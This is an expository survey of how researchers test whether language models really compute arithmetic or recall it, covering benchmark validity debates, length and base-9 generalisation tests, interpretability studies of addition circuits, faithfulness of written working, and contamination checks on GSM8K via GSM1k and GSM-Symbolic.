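The statistician Andrew Gelman tried to settle the argument by asking both sides to claim only what they could defend. In *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, Gelman (2025) responds to an article by another statistician, Weijie Su, that asks whether language models need statistical foundations. He answers that they would benefit from new statistical work but plainly do not need it, since they already exist and are useful. He says Recht goes too far in the other direction by calling statistics a bunch of arbitrary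 rules. Gelman thinks the NeurIPS checklist is dreadful, but that its faults are evidence only against the checklist itself. He values preregistration "for the science, not the p-values", but would not make it compulsory.

Recht had already quoted an earlier version of these remarks and agreed strongly with them. Su replied to Gelman that "need" was the right word. He argued that a model people cannot trust fails at its purpose, and that because its outputs are partly random, only statistical methods can establish how far to trust it. Hullman objected that Recht had made a straw man of her by implying that she wanted more checklist-style rules. Hardly anyone in this exchange argues that writing down a prediction leaves a researcher worse off, but the participants disagree about whether anyone should be able to require it.

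Koyejo answers that it depends on what people will do with the score. A benchmark can serve as a compass, which developers use to check whether a change was an improvement, or as a certificate, which shows someone else that a system is fit for use. Since the 1960s, evaluators of social programmes have called the first use formative evaluation, which helps to improve something during development, and the second summative evaluation, which judges it at the end. A compass only has to get the direction right, so the evidence it requires is Hardt's stable rankings. For a certificate, the level of the score has to mean something, which requires construct validity. In Koyejo's view, neither side persuades the other because the defenders of benchmarks are mostly defending their use as compasses, while the critics are attacking their use as certificates.

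The two uses also differ in who bears the loss from a mistake. A team that misreads a result it uses to guide its research wastes its own training run, but when a system passes a test it should have failed, the loss usually falls on users who had no part in the testing. A company that distrusts a benchmark can try the system on a small scale before relying on it. Regulators find this harder, because many of their powers take effect only after harm has occurred, and because companies will optimise for whatever threshold a rule sets. Regulators have the greatest need for evidence that outsiders can compare and contest.

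Koyejo warns against moving a score from one use to another without new evidence. This often happens with "the model does math." It may start as a developer's note that the latest version scores higher on word problems than the last one. A note like that needs no written hypothesis. When the developer repeats it to schools, it becomes a claim about how the model will do on problems the developer has never seen, and pupils will suffer if it is wrong. At that point it is reasonable to ask what result would have led the developer to withdraw it. Regulators have certificates for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo thinks researchers mostly do not yet know how to build one for open-ended systems in real use.

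## Addition and multiplication: whether a model computes or recalls

Addition problems are easy to generate and check, and researchers have studied the computation inside models as well as their answers. They still disagree about how to describe what a model does when it adds.

### Three ways to get a sum right

Suppose a model answers 83 when asked for 47 + 36. It may have recalled "47 + 36 = 83" from its training text. It may have combined partial rules, none of which gives the answer alone. For example, a number in the forties plus one in the thirties is between 70 and 88, and a number ending in 7 plus one ending in 6 ends in 3. Only 73 and 83 fit both rules, and a slightly better estimate of the sum's size is enough to choose 83. Or the model may have run a procedure that works for numbers of any length, such as adding column by column and carrying.

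| Hypothesis | Longer numbers | Rare numbers | An unfamiliar base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up stored sums | Failure once the sums are too long to have been in the training text | Worse the less often the sum appeared | The base-10 answer |
| Combines partial rules | Success as far as the rules reach, then a steep fall | Worse where training gave the rules little practice | Errors wherever base-10 rules give the wrong digit |
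| Runs a general procedure | Success, apart from slips that add up with length | No effect | Success, if the procedure can carry at a different number |

A model that fails to add in another base could still be using a general procedure to add in base 10. A mechanical adding machine, for example, carries correctly but works only in base 10.

The predictions also depend on how the model answers. If it answers at once, it has only the few steps of computation that produce the answer's tokens. If it writes out its working, it can do one column at a time and read back what it has written. If it passes the sum to a calculator or runs code, other software does the arithmetic. A model could recall sums in the first case and follow the school method in the second, so anyone who claims that a model can add needs to specify which case they mean.

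### Kripke's "quus"

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, in a book on Wittgenstein, imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to add 68 and 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic asks how they know that they have always meant addition by "plus", and not a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and quus, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Kripke accepted that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he doubted that anything in the person's past use of "plus" settles which function they meant.

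Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, put a language model in this person's place and treat its training text as the past use. They consider the reply that training gives the model a disposition to add, which would also cover new cases. The sceptic can then ask how anyone knows the disposition is to add and not to "quadd". Kripke's own answer was that a community of speakers keeps correcting its members, but a model under test is given only a fixed set of questions.

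Someone testing whether a model can add needs only a less radical version of the argument. For any finite list of sums, infinitely many functions agree with addition on the list and differ from it somewhere else. No number of right answers can therefore prove that the model adds correctly on every input, and more tests only lengthen the list. The same is true of people, so this doesn't show that models follow rules any less well than people do. Testers can apply the argument by working out which of these other functions they have some reason to expect, then testing the model on sums where those functions differ from addition.

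Testers should expect accuracy to drop sharply beyond a certain number of digits. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 added and subtracted perfectly with numbers up to 1,000 but got only some particular sums right beyond that. Barman and colleagues produced such cut-offs on purpose by training a small Llama model, with one billion parameters, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94% of new sums right within that range, 0.1% when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and none when they were three or four digits longer. Occasional slips can't explain this, because a column-by-column adder that gets 94% right at 15 digits should do nearly as well at 17.

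The collapse does not prove that the model had failed to learn to add. Barman and colleagues concede that longer numbers test both whether the model can keep track of more digits and whether it can add them. In a small Qwen model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, they changed only how the model marks each digit's position, without supplying any rule for carrying. Accuracy rose from 0% to 73% on numbers one or two digits over that limit, and from 0% to 34% on numbers three or four digits over it. So a good part of the failure came from losing track of which digits belong in the same column.

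They propose testing two abilities that they think a rule-follower needs. The first is abstraction, which means turning a particular problem into a formula and applying the formula to new values. They gave models 214 school word problems with the variables already named. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote the right formula for 191 of them. It then applied the formula correctly in 181 of those cases when the numbers were ordinary, but in only 90 when the numbers covered the widest range. The second ability is recursion, which means applying a rule repeatedly to its own output. The prompt for this test gave a rule for adding one column at a time, and the model had to write down every intermediate state.

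As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's share of correct sums fell from 90% to 39%, and that of the larger but older Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to 0%. Barman and colleagues conclude that models have not fully learned recursion, but a procedure with a steady error rate could explain most of Qwen's fall. Its 90% score at 5 digits corresponds to an error rate of about 2% per column, which predicts a score of about 48% at 35 digits. With 100 problems at each length, the actual 39% is not far from that. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama at 35 digits, so a steady error rate would not account for its fall to 0%.

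Qwen's correct sums are not good evidence that it followed the rule in the prompt. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a fully correct record of the intermediate states. In the other 66 cases, it either reached the right total some other way or did not record the states correctly. All ten models in the evaluation were open, and none was a frontier model.

### GPT-3 and the search for memorised sums

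OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic question in plain English. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 99.6% of two-digit additions, 65.5% of three-digit additions, 14.0% of four-digit additions and 3.5% of five-digit additions, all without written working. To check whether it was simply remembering the answers, the researchers searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test, in forms such as "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456". They found few and concluded that memorisation was not the main explanation.

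The search is good evidence that GPT-3 didn't look up those exact strings, although the search would have missed a table of sums or a phrase like "the total of 123 and 456". The scores are evidence that GPT-3 didn't follow a general procedure either. If its errors on three-digit sums had come from independent slips in each column, it should have got about 49% of the five-digit sums right. Partial rules fit both results best, but nobody had yet looked for any.

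The 2020 scores came from answers GPT-3 gave at once, without intermediate steps. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tested GPT-3 on additions of up to 30 digits and had it write out steps in some conditions. The steps raised its accuracy, and finer steps helped more than coarse ones, both on sums as long as the examples in the prompt and on longer ones. The 2020 scores therefore understated what GPT-3 could do with a written method to follow.

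### Common and uncommon numbers

If a model has a general procedure for multiplying, it should do about as well with 23 as with 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Its developers had published its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared in it. They asked GPT-J to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50, and defined the performance gap as

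Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was common in the training text than when it was rare, though even the rare numbers had appeared there millions of times. It did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23. The gap between common and rare rose to 90 points when the researchers instead counted how often the first number and the answer appeared close together in the training text, as one would expect if the model was partly recalling products. On addition problems, GPT-J got 88% right, and the two gaps were 17 and 22 points.

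Razeghi and colleagues rightly make no causal claim. Small and round numbers are common in ordinary text, and they are also easier to multiply by almost any method, so schoolchildren would probably show some of the same gap. A fairer comparison would match common and uncommon numbers for size and roundness. The gap also has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, so the smaller gap in addition doesn't show that GPT-J relied less on memory there. The same problem affects their most interesting exception, converting decades to years, where GPT-J got every answer right with 16 examples and the gap was zero. It may have learned the general rule of putting a zero on the end, but a model that had memorised all hundred answers would have had the same scores.

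Some evidence from the time points the other way. *Exploring Generalization Ability* also describes a model that was trained on 1,920 sums and got 68% of the test sums right. The model did no better on test sums whose two numbers had both appeared in its training sums than on the others. That counts against simple lookup in that model, but it is only weak evidence about GPT-J, which learned its arithmetic from ordinary text.

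The frequency study is out of date as a description of what models can do. Outsiders cannot repeat it on the leading models because their training text is secret.

### Sums in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests for recall without access to the training text. It keeps the method of solution the same but changes a condition that nearly all of that text assumes, such as that numbers are in base 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, the second column from the right counts nines, and a column carries when its sum reaches nine.

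In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 3 + 1 is 6. (In base 10, the same sum is 25 + 32 = 57, which is six nines and three.) A model that recalls the familiar sum or applies base-10 rules will answer 62.

Some sums don't separate the hypotheses this well. For example, 23 + 14 is 37 in both bases, because no column reaches nine. About 24% of sums of two random two-digit base-9 numbers have the same answer in both bases, so a model that always added in base 10 would still score about 24%. If a model's wrong answer to the sum above is often 62, it is using base 10, while scattered errors would suggest that it is working in base 9 but making mistakes.

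Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, along with ten other tasks changed in a similar way. A model might fail because it misinterpreted "base 9", so they added a control that asked for the next whole number after a given one. A model that answers 10 after 8, and 30 after 28, is interpreting base 9 correctly. Across the 11 tasks, the models usually did better than chance under the changed conditions but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones. GPT-4 showed this gap even when prompted to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the usual conditions.

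The drop in accuracy from base 10 to base 9 shows that the models' skill was partly specific to base 10, which rules out a procedure that works equally well in any base. It doesn't rule out a general procedure for adding in base 10. People who grew up with base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, even though they can add, because they have practised it less. The results come from 2023 models, which wrote much less working than current reasoning models do.

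### Multiplication with more digits

A recent benchmark varies the length of the numbers and the amount of calculation separately. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, summarise the difficulty of a product as

C = (total number of digits) × (number of non-zero digits).

C is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The problem 47 × 36 has four digits, all nonzero, so C is 16. The problem 4000 × 6000 has eight digits, two of them nonzero, so C is also 16. The researchers gave models 10,000 multiplication problems as text and as images, and some as speech. In a separate check, the models read or heard the numbers correctly over 99% of the time, so misreading cannot explain most of the errors.

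Accuracy fell steeply as C rose. In curves fitted to each model's results, accuracy on typed numerals fell to 50% at a C of about 53 for GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20. A product of two four-digit numbers without zeros has a C of 64. GPT-5.4's curve puts accuracy above 99% for three-digit by three-digit products and below 1% for five-digit by five-digit ones. Five-digit factors need 25 single-digit products where three-digit factors need 9, but a constant error rate per step would lower accuracy by only a percentage point or so. The fitted curve is S-shaped by construction and may exaggerate the drop, but occasional slips can't be the only cause.

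Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a C of 100. The researchers extended its test to 400, and it began to fail at around 360, for example on 1632178320 × 5683473970. It also took over an hour for each set of questions, while the other models took minutes, and it produced at least ten times as much text. The scores therefore reflect both ability and the amount of working, which a ranking by accuracy alone would not show.

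### How researchers intervene on neurons

Behavioral tests can only compare predictions about a model's answers. Some researchers have instead looked for the mechanism, the internal computation that produces the answer. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token to another, and blocks of artificial neurons transform the information at each token. A neuron's activation is a number measuring how strongly the neuron responds to the prompt.

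Finding that a neuron responds to even numbers doesn't show that the model uses it for arithmetic. To find out, researchers change the activation and watch the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the activations.
2. Run it on the prompt of interest, "226 − 68 =", and replace the activation of one component with the stored one.
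3. Measure how far the probability of the right answer, r = 158, falls and how far that of the other prompt's answer, r′ = 38, rises.

The effect of the component is

E = ½ [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ],

where P is the probability before the replacement and P\* the probability after it. Averaged over many prompts, a large E means that the component matters for arithmetic. The components that matter together make up a circuit. To check that they had found enough of it, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. On a scale from 0, for a model with every component averaged out, to 1, for the intact model, the circuit scored 0.96.

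### A bag of heuristics

In Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many had simple patterns. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others responded to even numbers, to certain final digits, or to two identical numbers. Many of these neurons raise the probability of the answers that fit their pattern. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates, a final digit of 8 reduces them to three, and a few more rules are enough to single out 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither memorisation of sums nor a proper algorithm. This evidence from inside the model supports the second of the three hypotheses about 47 + 36,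 that the model uses partial rules.

They tested it by switching neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the type, and fell less on other problems. They also chose neurons separately for each problem. Switching off neurons whose patterns fitted the problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose patterns didn't. The numbers had to match because switching off enough neurons would ruin any model's arithmetic.

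Problems the model failed had slightly more matching neurons than problems it solved, although the researchers had expected it to fail where it had too few rules. The neurons' combined contribution towards the right answer was a little weaker in the failures, so the researchers now attribute them to weak or unreliable rules. They also studied Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. The earliest version that was good at arithmetic already used the same kind of mechanism, which became more like the final one as training went on. The researchers saw no sign that the model had first used some other method.

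Two choices limit these findings. The researchers defined the rule types themselves by looking at the plots, and counted a neuron as belonging to a type if 60% of the relevant prompts overlapped. By this standard they could classify 91% of the important neurons. They also used only numbers that the model processes as a single token, which in Llama-3-8B means numbers up to 1,000. A model that receives numbers as whole tokens can hardly add them digit by digit, and the researchers say that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

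### Addition with clock dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each T is like a clock dial with T hours. On the ten-hour dial, 68 falls at 8 and 57 at 7. Turning the hand 8 hours and then 7 more takes it past the top to 5, the last digit of 125. On the hundred-hour dial, the result is 25, and the position along the line distinguishes 25 from 125. The hundred-hour dial could give the last two digits by itself, but its neighbouring numbers are less than four degrees apart and easy to confuse, so the smaller dials make the result more reliable. Researchers had earlier found this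 "Clock" algorithm in small networks trained only on clock arithmetic.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' dials to the last token. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into dials for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn those into an answer. To show that the model uses the dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its internal state for a number with one they built from the formula. On their measure of how far a replacement restores the right answer, the model's own state scored 8.3, the state built from the formula scored 7.2, and a state built from powers of a instead of circles scored 3.1. The formula had no such effect when they fitted it to numbers in a scrambled order, so it doesn't work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

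The researchers couldn't isolate the most important step, the computation that combines the dials. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also found weaker evidence for the sum's dials in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the best at adding, with 98% of its answers right. They acknowledge that a model may use the Clock together with other methods.

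### Whether the accounts agree

Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude gives a third description. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) summarises it as two pathways, one that processes numbers coarsely and one that processes them in finer detail. For 36 + 59, a coarse pathway could place the answer near 95 and a fine one could determine that it ends in 5.

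All three accounts agree that, when these models answer short problems immediately, they don't simply look up a stored sum, and none describes the school method of carrying. They also agree on much of the detail. In each, the models rely mainly on rough size and final digits, and a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 is what we would expect if part of the model uses a dial with ten hours. Nikankin and colleagues say that features like the dials are only part of a larger set of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the dials as a complex algorithm that the models learned from ordinary text. They differ partly over what counts as an algorithm, but experiments could settle how much of the neurons' behavior the dials leave unexplained. In GPT-J, artificial activations calculated from the dials gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones, which leaves room for other rules.

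Neither description amounts to a procedure for numbers of any length. The largest dial has only a hundred positions, and the experiments covered only numbers that the models read as one token. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b on numbers of up to nine digits. The researchers concluded that the model had not learned general rules and that its method changed with the number of digits. This was despite the fact that its larger sibling reads each digit separately, which might have favored a single general method in this family of models. Accurate dials don't guarantee a general procedure either. Barman and colleagues gave their small Llama model extra training to make the last digit of the sum easier to read from its internal state. A simple classifier's accuracy on that digit rose from 13% to 85%, but the model still got only 0.1% of sums right when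 the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

Apart from Anthropic's, all of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized models, so a current frontier model may add differently.

### Predicting which problems will fail

An account of the mechanism is more convincing if it predicts something its authors did not already know. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which individual problems a model would get right. They gave 13 open models the same 2,000 problems as numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). The median model got 87% right with numerals, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

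For each model, the researchers found the 1% of units that contributed most to its answers when problems were written in numerals, then measured how much those units contributed when a problem was written in words. The measure uses the model's own answer, right or wrong, so it needs no answer key. When the numeral units contributed little, the model almost always got the problem wrong. When they contributed more, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. The measure is better at predicting failure than success, which makes sense if these units are necessary for a right answer but not sufficient.

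The circuit measure was a modest predictor of success on a single problem, with a typical correlation of about 0.4 in English and 0.3 in Spanish and Italian. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did about as well in English and clearly better in the other two languages. The circuit measure still added some information in all three. De Varda and colleagues point out that they know which units take part but not what those units compute, so the result doesn't favour heuristics over dials.

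Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a small set of heuristic neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed it in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and at least 80% in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

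Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. But the activations they copied came from late layers of a run that had solved the same problem, so those activations may simply contain the answer. That would show that the model stores answers in the same form whatever the format, but not that the failed run used the same circuit. The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on how much the formats share, since de Varda and colleagues found little overlap between the units for numerals and for words. This may be because Naganna and colleagues selected their neurons using only problems the model had solved, which are the ones where the numeral circuit tends to take part.

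### Written working and calculators

A model that writes out a long multiplication and gets the right answer may not have used the working to get it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests this on products of two-digit numbers by changing the working. For 47 × 36, the model writes 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 30 = 1410, and adds them to get 1692. The researchers change 282 to, say, 285 and let the model continue. If the model adds the written numbers, it will write 1695. If it still writes 1692, it got the answer some other way.

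They used such trials to train a classifier to predict, from the model's internal state, whether the answer depends on the written products. Its accuracy ranged from 83% to 91% across their tasks. It classified the answer as dependent on the written products in about 66% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 60% for Gemma-2-9B and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B. In 24% of Qwen's cases, the working was coherent but, according to the classifier, the answer had not come from it.

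Hong and colleagues call these cases direct recall, but the label covers every answer that didn't exactly follow the altered number. It would include a model that noticed the mistake and corrected it, or one that added wrongly. Recall is possible here, since there are only 8,100 products of two-digit numbers. A model can't recall whole products of ten-digit numbers, so when Gemini 3.1 Pro gets those right after pages of working, the working is much more likely to have produced the answer. Training can also change how the working relates to the answer. When the researchers rewarded models for agreement between the two, the models' internal computation in multiplication shifted towards the steps they wrote down.

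These tests work only if the model has no calculator and can't run code. With those tools, a correct product shows that the model chose the right operation and copied the numbers correctly. That skill is useful and may be all a user needs, but it isn't evidence of how the model itself adds or multiplies. Getting that evidence requires switching the tools off, and it may be hard to tell from outside whether they are off in a commercial product.

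## School word problems rewritten with new numbers and wording

Unlike a bare sum, a word problem requires the solver to work out which calculations to do. The best-known collection is GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021 with 7,473 problems for training models and 1,319 for testing them. In one, the solver must find how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). The problems take two to eight steps, use only the four basic operations, and almost always have a positive whole number as the answer.

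People read high scores on GSM8K as evidence of mathematical reasoning because the stories vary, the solver has to choose and order several steps, and a random guess is almost never right. By June 2024, the best models scored over 95%. But the problems and their worked solutions have been on the web since 2021, so a model could have memorised the answers or the steps for a particular story.

Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to write a new test meant to match the old one closely and keep it secret. The other is to turn each old problem into a template whose names and numbers a program fills in. A new test has fresh stories, but people have to write it, and it may be easier or harder than the original. Templates give any number of variants with known answers, but the stories stay the same, so a model that had memorized the steps for each one could still pass.

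### A new test of matched difficulty

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da et al., 2024) introduced GSM1k, a test made for the data company Scale AI. People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems estimated to take the same number of steps and wrote a new problem with that many steps. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This check and an audit left 1,375 of 2,108 drafts. The researchers dropped another 170 to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with larger numbers.

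GSM1k was compared with GSM8K in three ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both tests.

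These checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but they could miss a small one. The gap between the two timed averages has a standard error of about 0.4 problems if the rounds are independent, so GSM1k could be slightly easier or harder. The two older models can't have memorised either test, but both are weak, and a weak model may fail equally often on two tests even if a strong model would find one harder.

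The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scores fell for Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. If a model solves 80% of such problems, chance alone can easily produce a 3-point gap between tests of this size. An 8-point drop is too large to be chance, but a 2-point drop in a single model means little unless other models in its family show the same pattern.

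Even the models whose scores fell most could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of GSM1k. The lack of a drop in the leading models is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either these models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers kept the test out of the training data. They favour the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Strong models also have less room to drop, because if a model can solve 95% of new problems, memorised answers can add at most 5 points to its score on the old ones.

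To see whether the drops came from exposure to GSM8K, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test:

L = (1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where the xᵢ are the tokens of a problem and c is its number of characters. Models usually give a higher probability to text they trained on. Across the models, L and the drop had a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would mean a much stronger relationship, but the figure in the main text fits the other statistics better. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks.

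Some models don't fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest L of any model and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models had a high L and hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. One Mistral variant, Math-Shepherd, had a large drop and a low L. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reinforcement learning revealed the right steps for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Both practices would inflate the score even if the training data contained no test problems.

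### Templates with new names, numbers and clauses

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, used templates. The group, mostly at Apple, took 100 problems from the GSM8K test and marked which names and numbers could change. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the question is what a 60-minute call costs. A template for it could read: "A call from a *place* costs *a* dollars a minute. After *m* minutes, the price drops to *b*. How much does an *n*-minute call cost?" The answer is

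cost = a × m + b × (n − m), with b < a and m < n.

Some conditions keep the story sensible, and others make sure the answer is a whole number where it should be. The researchers also added and removed clauses to change the difficulty.

| Version | What changes | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31 |
| New numbers (for example) | $0.80 for 5 minutes, then $0.40, for a 30-minute call | 5 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.40 | $14 |
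| One clause fewer | The price never drops | 60 × 0.60 | $36 |
| One clause more | The price drops again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes | 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 | $24 |
| Two clauses more | Bills over $10 also get a 25% discount | 24 × 0.75 | $18 |

Another version of the test adds a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

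The researchers generated 50 variants of each problem, making 50 sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models. Each prompt contained eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step working. The table shows accuracy in percent. Except for the original problems, each figure is an average over the sets.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant sentence |
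|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Most models scored close to their original level when only the names changed, and new numbers lowered their scores more. This is evidence against recall of the exact text, because new names should disrupt that too. Extra clauses cut the small models' accuracy by more than half but hardly affected o1-preview. Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered every model's accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues take the results as support for the hypothesis that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data.

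The paper states that all models did worse with new names and numbers, but o1-mini scored slightly higher on the changed problems than on the 100 originals. The full results also give several base models the same scores, to the first decimal place, as their instruction-tuned versions, which is probably a mistake. That problem doesn't affect the six models above.

### Whether the drops exceed chance

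Scores mostly drop only slightly when names and numbers change, and critics have questioned whether the drops are real. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average score on the 50 new sets with the original score, which they treated as exact. For Phi-3-mini, scores on the new sets have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the standard error of their average is 2.9/√50, or about 0.4. The model's drop of 4.3 points is about ten times that. By this test, the drops were significant for nearly all the models; GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B were exceptions.

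*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) uses the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as an example of weak statistics. It argues for a test that counts the uncertainty in both the original score and the score on rewritten problems. Phi-3-mini's original score of 85% comes from only 100 problems, so its standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points, and the drop on rewritten problems is only 1.2 standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but reply that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

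The first test shows that Phi-3-mini did better on these 100 original problems than on their variants on average. It can't show that the originals were unusually easy for the model, as they would be if it had memorised them. If the original numbers were another random choice from the templates, the original score would be like the score on a 51st set of variants, and a score 1.5 standard deviations above the average would not be unusual.

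The pattern across models is better evidence, because 21 of the 25 scored higher on the originals. If the models' results were independent, luck would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 2,000 tries. But the models all took the same 100 problems, so if the original numbers are slightly easier than the new ones, nearly every model will score lower on the new versions, whether or not it has seen the originals.

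Mirzadeh and colleagues also treat the spread in scores between sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma-2-9B's best and worst sets were over 12 points apart. But a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of 4 points across sets of 100, and Gemma's was 3. With 50 sets, a standard deviation of 3 points typically puts the best and worst about 13 points apart. The spread does show that models can solve a problem with some numbers and fail it with others, so they aren't using a procedure that never fails, but they could be using one that sometimes makes mistakes.

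### Whether the variants are harder

To get enough variants, Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the range of the numbers a little, which produced more three-digit answers. They argue that this hardly matters because Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3-medium add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But the problems also require multiplication and division, and on problems with several steps, even a 1% error rate per operation would lower the score by several points. That could explain a good part of a 4-point drop. Researchers could test this directly by giving the models the calculation from each variant without the story. If the models fail those calculations as often as they fail the word problems, the drop comes from arithmetic and not from choosing the wrong steps.

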